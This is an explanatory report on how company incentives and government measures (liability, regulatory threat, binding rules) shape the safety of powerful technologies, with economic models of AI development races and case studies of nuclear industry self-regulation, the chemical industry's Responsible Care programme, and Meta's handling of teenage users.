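# How technology companies and governments together determine whether powerful technologies turn out safe

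## How company decisions and government action each affect safety

The safety of a powerful technology depends on the companies that make and distribute it and on the governments that regulate them. Nuclear plant operators, chemical manufacturers, social media companies and artificial intelligence (AI) developers have all had to decide how much to spend on preventing harm that would fall mostly on other people. Governments have had to decide how much of that choice to leave to the companies. Economists developed much of the theory behind these decisions while studying pollution, and since about 2013 a smaller group of researchers has applied similar methods to competition between AI developers.

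### Four routes from companies to safety

Companies affect safety most directly through what they build and when they release it. Whether someone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies also choose how fast to develop new models. A frontier developer, which trains AI models among the most capable in existence, divides the same supply of chips between serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety.

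Companies also make agreements with their rivals, such as shared standards, inspection schemes and voluntary commitments. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Breaking one carries no penalty, so a company can stay out, do only part of what it promised, or comply in ways that outsiders can't check, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out. It can also be a free rider, benefiting from an industry scheme's reputation without doing its share. The law sometimes hinders cooperation too. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination over the speed of AI development are legally difficult and would need government support.

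A third way companies affect safety is by controlling what others can do with their services. A gatekeeper such as an app store can insist on precautions that no law requires, because other companies need it to reach users. Chip makers and cloud providers have some of the same leverage. Whether they use it depends a good deal on who pays and who benefits. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a supply chain in which one language-model provider sells to several competing firms that build products on the model. Competition generally led the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider could spend too little, because its revenue did not reflect the full benefit of its spending.

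Finally, companies affect safety through politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government while arguing that state AI rules could weaken American competitiveness. Google asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blamed AI companies for the race they now complain about, because they had stalled broad regulation for years. Companies also lobby for rules, which may serve their own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

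### What a precaution is worth to the firm that pays for it

Suppose a firm can spend $20 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth $100 million to society. But the firm will spend the money only if it would bear more than 20% of the loss. If it bears 10%, the precaution saves it $10 million, and the firm skips it. The other 90% of the loss is an externality, a harm or benefit from a company's action that falls on others and doesn't appear in the company's own accounts.

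A firm can bear as little as 10% of the damage from an accident without any wrongdoing. A firm worth $1 billion cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards, so it bears at most a tenth of the damage from a $10 billion accident. Its managers or staff may also care about safety for its own sake, but in this example they would have to value it at more than $10 million to change the decision.

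### What governments can change

A statute can require the precaution, but it needs a penalty behind it because a firm that ignores the law still gains $10 million. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed $20 million. Outside inspection also depends on legal force, according to Karpf, who notes that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it.

Liability changes how much of the loss the firm bears. If a legislature or court raises the firm's share from 10% to 25%, the precaution becomes worth $25 million to the firm, which then takes it without being ordered to. Liability doesn't require the government to know which precaution is best, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Amodei argues, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes and endorses, that AI needs both liability and regulation, since neither is enough alone.

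Governments are also customers. A contract that earns a company more than $10 million in profit, open only to firms that take the precaution, would give the company enough reason to take it. Government purchasing can also discourage precautions. When Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the department cut its use of them, and Axios reported that OpenAI announced its own deal with the military within hours.

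Export controls don't change the maker's 2%. They restrict which foreign buyers can get the product, so their effect on safety depends on what those buyers would have done with it. The seller loses those sales.

Any of these measures can change a firm's behaviour before it is in place. Regulatory threat is the chance that a government will impose rules if companies do not act first. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a law that would cost the firm $80 million, and taking the precaution voluntarily would cut this chance to 10%. The expected cost of the law would fall from $24 million to $8 million, a gain of $16 million. With the $10 million it saves on its own share of accident losses, the firm would gain $26 million from a $20 million precaution, so it would take it. But the threat has to be believable. If the chance of the law were only 10% at first, removing the threat altogether would be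 worth $8 million. The firm's total gain would then be $18 million, and it would still skip the precaution.

### Acting before the law does

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how firms restrain themselves to head off legislation. They treat politics as something like a market, which takes effort to enter because consumers who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether a campaign is still worth the effort, and a fight over legislation follows only if they go ahead. In ordinary models of market entry, an incumbent keeps a competitor out by making entry less profitable, whereas firms in this model keep consumers out of politics by making them better off in advance, so that they have less to gain from a campaign.

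Suppose, in the numerical example, that the $80 million law is stricter than the voluntary precaution and would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. The public bears 90% of the losses, so the law is worth $135 million to it. If a campaign costs $60 million and is sure to succeed, people will campaign. But if the firm has already reduced the risk to 1% voluntarily, the law is worth only $45 million more to the public, which is less than the campaign costs, so people won't campaign. The risk then stays at 1%, twice what it would be under the law.

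A voluntary step can therefore be weaker than the law it averts, because the firm only has to offer enough that the further gain from a law would be smaller than the cost of organising to get it. The harder it is for people to organise, the less the firm has to offer. The weaker step may still be better overall. In the example, it saves society $100 million at a cost of $20 million, a net gain of $80 million. The law would save $150 million but cost the firm $80 million and the campaigners $60 million, a net gain of $10 million.

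All this assumes the public knows how much the voluntary step reduces the risk. If the precaution is mostly for show and the risk is still 2%, campaigners who believe the firm's claims will give up a law worth $135 million to them.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for that threat and found that rising membership led firms to cut their releases of toxic chemical waste. It is less settled whether voluntary action then weakens the demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does private regulation preempt public regulation*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. A later replication,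 reported in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), found no such effect in its full sample. Among participants who passed a check on the experimental manipulation, the effect was under two points out of 100. This seriously weakens the claim about public opinion. It matters less for the claim about activists and officials, who organise the campaigns and write the laws, because the replication's conclusions concern lay people.

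### When a rival does not act

The firm in the example has had no competitors so far. Suppose that acting would lose it $30 million in sales to a rival that does not act, perhaps because the careful product comes out later. Gains of $26 million now stand against costs of $50 million, and the firm skips the precaution again. If the rival faces the same choice, the net results in millions of dollars are:

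| | Rival acts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm acts | firm +6, rival +6 | firm −24, rival +30 |
| Firm skips | firm +30, rival −24 | firm 0, rival 0 |

Both firms do better if both take precautions than if neither does, yet each gains by skipping them, whatever the other chooses. This is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts precautions because its rivals might. The table overstates the incentive to act, because it assumes that a firm's restraint lowers only its own chance of facing the law, while legislators usually regulate whole industries. If one firm's restraint is enough to dissuade them, the other gets the same $16 million without spending anything, which is called free riding.

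A rule that binds both firms removes the $30 million loss, because neither can win sales by skipping. (Society never lost that money; it moved from one firm to the other.) But the expected penalty must be larger than before, at more than $40 million, because a firm that secretly skips while its rival complies saves $20 million, wins $30 million in sales and loses $10 million through its share of accident losses. Firms may also lobby against such a rule because, once it is in place, there is no threat left to avert and each firm pays $20 million to save itself $10 million, even though society gains a net $80 million from each firm that complies.

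*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the AI version of this race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

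When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, one of n teams that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety.

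More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the same two teams with full enmity can see each other's capabilities. This is because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

That last result depends on teams choosing once and never reacting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Both firms risk a shared disaster whenever the leader is above the threshold. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, the firms may either race or pace themselves, slowing down so that safety can keep up. If the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, even with no government involved. Openness helps in this model because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival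 responds.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a numerical example to separate the effects of two forces, the externality (harm that falls on others) and the contest for business, which a slower firm loses. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. Removing only the contest for business lowers it to 12%, and removing only the externality lowers it to 33%. Gan takes the 75% from someone else's scenario as an input, so the differences between these cases are more informative than the percentages themselves.

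Two of Gan's other results are relevant to what a government should require. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the same restraint by all of them. Requiring every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

There is a little experimental evidence as well. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which two players, acting as companies, choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in each round. Unsafe always earns more in that round, but its downside comes later as accumulated risk. The player with the most progress wins a prize. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on what their opponent had done before, and those who had fallen behind leaned more towards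 Unsafe. This is roughly the pattern the theory predicts, though players in a laboratory are a weak guide to how corporate boards behave.

A rule that binds everyone can also be too strict. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) modelled a race in which teams that ignore precautions move faster. If they move 1.5 times as fast, private and collective interests conflict only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, the group as a whole gains from taking the risk, so punishing all risk-taking makes it worse off. A regulator may not know in advance which range applies. Han and colleagues propose letting teams decide whether to pledge safe conduct and punishing only those that break a pledge. This approach depends on the punishment, which most voluntary commitments lack.

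### The race to the top

Competition can also reward care. In a race to the top, companies copy a rival's precautions to win staff, customers or good press. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in it afterwards. In the numerical example, the careful firm facing a careless rival was $24 million short. If its reputation brings in recruits and customers worth more than that, it will take precautions even without a rule.

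Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further and argues that the pressure to release new models has itself created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as intended. This seems right for faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing for the 90% of the accident loss that falls on people who never bought the product.

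Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and he has a company to promote. Similar safety policies at rival developers are also inconclusive, since Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain them equally well. Copying can also be slow. Steven Adler points out in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and he argues that pressure to be safer does not guarantee that everyone acts safely.

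The more serious objection is that leading a race speeds it up. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." According to thezvi, Anthropic's lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, which isn't worth it if the best current practice is still inadequate, especially as Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. The disagreement is about how much caution rivals copy from the leader and how much faster they go to catch up. Amodei's stories about recruits are relevant only to how much caution rivals copy.

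### Questions to ask of each case

In a real case nobody knows the probabilities, and the company and the government both have reasons to claim the credit. It helps to ask:

- What did the company do, and by which of the four routes?
- What did it stand to gain or lose, including to rivals?
- What did the government do or threaten beforehand, and what did it do afterwards?
- What does the evidence show about harm itself, as distinct from promises and published policies?
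- What would probably have happened without the company's act, and what without the government's?

The last of these questions is the hardest, and the shares of credit need not add up to 100%. In the example, the firm would have skipped the precaution without the threat of a law, so the threat was necessary. The firm's decision was also necessary, because the law had only a 30% chance of passing. If the firm had borne 25% of the accident loss, it would have acted without the threat, and the threat would deserve no credit. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these firms they are looking at, but they can often see how rivals behaved under the same rules and whether the precaution lasted after the threat had passed.

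## Nuclear operators and chemical makers that policed themselves

American nuclear utilities began to regulate themselves after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and American chemical makers did so after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Companies in both industries feared that one firm's accident would turn the public against them all, and both schemes relied heavily on peer pressure. Researchers think well of the nuclear scheme. The chemical scheme seems to have reduced accidents in its early years, but its members cut pollution no faster than other firms and possibly more slowly.

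### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the accident, although no law required it. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, attributes this to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents. The Act requires all reactor owners to contribute to the damages from a serious accident at any one reactor, so the utilities were in effect insuring each other. They also shared a political risk, because neither the public nor the government would let nuclear plants operate if they had many accidents, as the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later observed. In 1994, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* named this shared exposure in its title and credited self-regulation with much of the industry's improvement.

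INPO regularly sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities. The team judges how well the utility runs the plant, a higher standard than obeying the law. According to industry slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, utilities help develop the standards but INPO has the final say, and its reports are confidential. If managers don't fix the problems the team finds, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, but a review by senior executives strengthened it.

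INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it also shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session every year. Grades affect insurance premiums, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance at all. Ellis, a former head of INPO, stresses that it works only on nuclear safety.

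INPO cannot fine a utility or order it to close a reactor, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can do both. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The paper adds that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

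### Peach Bottom

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO spent more than two years trying to get the Philadelphia Electric Company to change before the NRC closed the plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted this history in a confidential letter to the company's board. Austin, the company's president at the time, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the two top executives. The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate found the managers so defensive that he sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor's power, he met privately with the two executives. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had improved the plant's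 grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An informant's tip had led it to discover that night-shift operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. In the company's own interviews, staff described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had inspected the plant the previous October, so the sleeping began either before that visit or within weeks of it.

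In its first recovery plan, the company put most of the blame on the operators. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but any improvement was unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. The NRC didn't accept the company's account either. INPO inspected again in September and gave the plant another 5. When its team presented a list of problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

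Pate's letter to the board followed in January 1988. Austin forwarded it on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). In April the company produced a comprehensive plan, after what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called "considerable prodding" from it and other outside organisations. The NRC also imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest at the time, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown, which lasted until 1989, cost the company about $250 million, or about 200 times the fine.

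INPO had diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its low grades, private meetings and influence on insurance premiums were not enough to make the company act. After the shutdown, INPO probably helped bring about a deeper reform, because it kept insisting that senior management was at fault. The NRC had reached much the same view, though, so it might have forced the same changes without INPO.

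### The nuclear safety record and the objections to INPO

By the industry's count, the typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from less than 60% of their maximum to nearly 90%. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. Wolak and Taylor compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, and they partly credit INPO's monitoring and incentives for the nuclear sector's relative success.

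It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because all the operators joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) notes this problem in concentrated industries generally. After 1979, the NRC also imposed new requirements, operators gained experience and some troubled plants closed. Utilities lose money whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, so they had their own reason to prevent shutdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) credits NRC interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants.

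The absence of meltdowns is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a watchdog's critique of the NRC, quotes a commissioner who said in 1985 that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. If that estimate was right, there was about a 50% chance of reaching 2005 without such an accident even if safety did not improve.

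There was also a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC inspectors were so concerned about corrosion there that they prepared an emergency order to shut the plant down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, when INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

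Davis-Besse is relevant to a common objection to INPO, that the regulator behind it, the NRC, is too close to the industry. POGO quotes an NRC official complaining in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure when it didn't have to. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the NRC's safety culture is at least as bad as those of the plants it had to correct. If utilities stop believing that the NRC will close a plant, INPO loses much of its leverage too.

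Critics also object to the secrecy. INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade more than a year before the shutdown, and people living nearby had no way of knowing. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff franker with inspectors, but outsiders cannot check whether INPO is strict with the companies that pay for it.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched its Responsible Care scheme in the United States in the late 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) points out that the association also expected tougher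 regulation.

All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, and King and Lenox remark that a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

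Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested this by asking 192 facilities nine questions by phone. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, two years after the association had introduced voluntary peer reviews, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information.

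### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox used a federal database of toxic emissions, which larger factories have had to report since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. The number of member firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the plants.

They first weighted emissions by toxicity, dividing the pounds of each chemical by the size of spill that requires an emergency response. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Adding up 246 chemicals gave each plant a total, E. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of size s, measured by its number of employees:

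E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant's score is the standardised gap between E and E*. A positive score means the plant is dirtier than expected for its size and products. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. Improvement is the fall in the score from one year to the next.

Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. King and Lenox then estimated the difference that membership made to yearly improvement. They did this once by comparing members with non-members of similar size, visibility and past emissions, and once by also removing every fixed difference between firms or plants. Negative numbers mean that members improved more slowly, and the standard errors are in brackets:

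| | Members against non-members | Fixed differences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.070 (0.040) |
| Plants | −0.021 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.021) |

Only the results in the first column are statistically significant, and they are small. The standard deviation of a firm's yearly change was about 0.40, roughly nine times the estimated effect. The second method better controls for hidden differences between firms, but it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore consider the evidence of harm weak and are more confident that membership brought no benefit.

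They also compared the years before and after 1990 and found that non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so members were getting cleaner, but hardly any faster than before the programme. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention towards the firms that had not joined. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

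The main problem with these results is that firms chose whether to join. The comparison makes the programme look worse than it was if firms that found pollution hard to cut joined to get help or deflect criticism, and better than it was if the firms that joined were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the production data King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

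Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own method relies on the fact that a firm joins as a whole while its plants face different local conditions. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership would cost Dow less and it would be more likely to join. If it did, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. They used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether each plant would be in the programme, and estimated the effect of membership from that predicted variation. For a sample that included firms with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. The method assumes that what a firm learns at one plant doesn't reduce pollution at another. If Dow used lessons from New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana, the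 programme would look better than it was.

An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no clear average effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms over the same years. It found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme, and 15.1% more relative to their size. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership set a plant back about four years. The estimate changed so much between versions that 15.9% is not a precise measure of the harm, but neither version contains evidence that the programme reduced pollution on average.

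### Accidents and outside audits

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain, but even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

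A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on others. Firms therefore have reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. Li and colleagues suggest a similar role for self-interest in their 2014 draft. They also found no significant safety benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other firms had caught up.

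In 2002 the association announced that it would replace the codes with a management system and make audits by independent firms compulsory from 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. But in a later study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019, published version) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either.

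The audits may have failed because a firm can pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. Auditors check that it has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* now lists more than 2,000 outside audits and a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell from these figures whether the programme caused the reduction.

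### Why the nuclear scheme did better

King and Lenox concluded that a scheme like Responsible Care probably needs explicit sanctions, imposed by outsiders who know how each firm is performing. The disappointing audit results are consistent with this, because auditors who check paperwork know little about emissions and cannot punish anyone for them. But Peach Bottom suggests the sanction has to be severe. INPO could embarrass the company's executives and affect its insurance premiums, and the company still changed little until it faced a $250 million shutdown.

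Shared exposure to one firm's accident cannot be the whole explanation, because chemical makers had it too. They mainly shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion as well as by cutting pollution, as King and Lenox point out. The utilities shared a reputation too, but they also had a legal duty to help pay for each other's accidents.

Nuclear operators are fewer and more alike than chemical firms. An engineer from one reactor can judge how people run another, and a ranking of plants is meaningful to every operator. Chemical firms are harder to compare because they make everything from industrial gases to synthetic fibres. But two academics scored 1,500 firms from public data, so the association could have ranked its own members.

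In the 1980s most utilities also had captive customers, so they could pass on the cost of safety and share what they learned without helping a competitor. This probably made INPO easier to set up, but it didn't stop Philadelphia Electric from neglecting its plant. Many reactors have sold their power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and automatic shutdowns have remained rare, so INPO seems to work even when utilities compete.

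INPO also doesn't lobby, whereas the chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. The offshore oil industry shows why this difference might matter. The American Petroleum Institute was the industry's main lobbyist and also wrote many of its safety standards. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The Interior Department relied on those standards when writing its own rules.

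The nuclear industry's strong regulator is probably the most important difference. A nuclear operator that ignored INPO risked attention from an agency that could close its plant. Chemical makers had regulators too, but a firm that ignored the Responsible Care codes had nothing to fear from those regulators unless it also broke the law. Over time the law took over much of the programme's role, with government rules covering 13% of the original Responsible Care practices in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues.

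Offshore oil also provides a rough test of how much regulation matters, because many of the same companies drill in both American and European waters. After the Piper Alpha rig explosion of 1988, Britain required operators to show that they had a complete safety management system. The American Petroleum Institute resisted a similar rule for years, and the United States adopted one only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones.

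## Meta and the safety of teenagers on its platforms

No US federal agency has ever licensed Facebook or Instagram or approved their design, as the NRC does for nuclear reactors. So for more than a decade Meta, which owns both, largely decided for itself how to protect teenagers. It added protections throughout that time but delayed several that its staff had considered, apparently because they would have reduced teenagers' use of its apps. The biggest changes came in 2026, when American courts began to rule against Meta.

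### Why time spent matters to Meta

Meta's apps are free, and nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. That revenue reached $201 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The longer people stay on an app, the more advertisements Meta can show them.

Ranking helps keep teenagers on Meta's platforms. Software estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Leaked documents revealed that under weights Facebook adopted in 2018, a like counted for 1 point and a substantial comment for 30. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a substantial comment would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a substantial comment would score 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95,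 so it would appear higher despite being a quarter as likely to get a like. The weights did not reflect whether users felt better or worse afterwards.

Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and notifications bring people back. Teenagers are especially valuable to platforms because they may stay for decades. According to court filings quoted by Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted teenagers' time on the apps to be the top goal for 2017.

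The law gave Meta little incentive to prevent the harm. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts do not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone libelled in a newspaper's letters page can sue the newspaper, but someone libelled on Facebook can usually sue only the person who wrote the post. Congress wanted websites to be able to remove offensive material without becoming liable for everything they missed. Without some such protection, a site with billions of posts might have to delete anything contentious. But this protection also meant that Meta bore almost none of the legal cost of harm from users' posts.

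### What Meta's staff found and proposed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and to Congress. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 other issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both sets of figures are based on what users believed about Instagram's effect on them, and those beliefs may have been wrong.

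Meta had tried a better test in 2020, under the name Project Mercury. Its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen, and people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta then ended the research, according to filings by school districts suing the company. But Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot to see whether its design could overcome expectation effects, and that it could not, according to Legal Reader.

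This objection is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know it and may feel better because they expected to. It is a less convincing reason for stopping altogether, since Meta had the money and data to design a better experiment.

Strangers can't see what a teenager with a private account posts. Court filings summarised in Briefly's *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long* allege that in 2019 Meta considered making all teenagers' accounts private, but rejected the idea because it would "likely smash engagement". In 2020 its growth team estimated that Meta would lose 1.5 million teenage users if it made the change, according to the filings Tech Oversight quotes.

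As a compromise, in 2021 Instagram began pre-selecting the private option when younger teenagers signed up, but let them switch easily to a public account. Stone said that in internal tests, eight out of ten young people kept the private setting (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). Meta began making existing teenage accounts private in September 2024, five years after it had first considered doing so.

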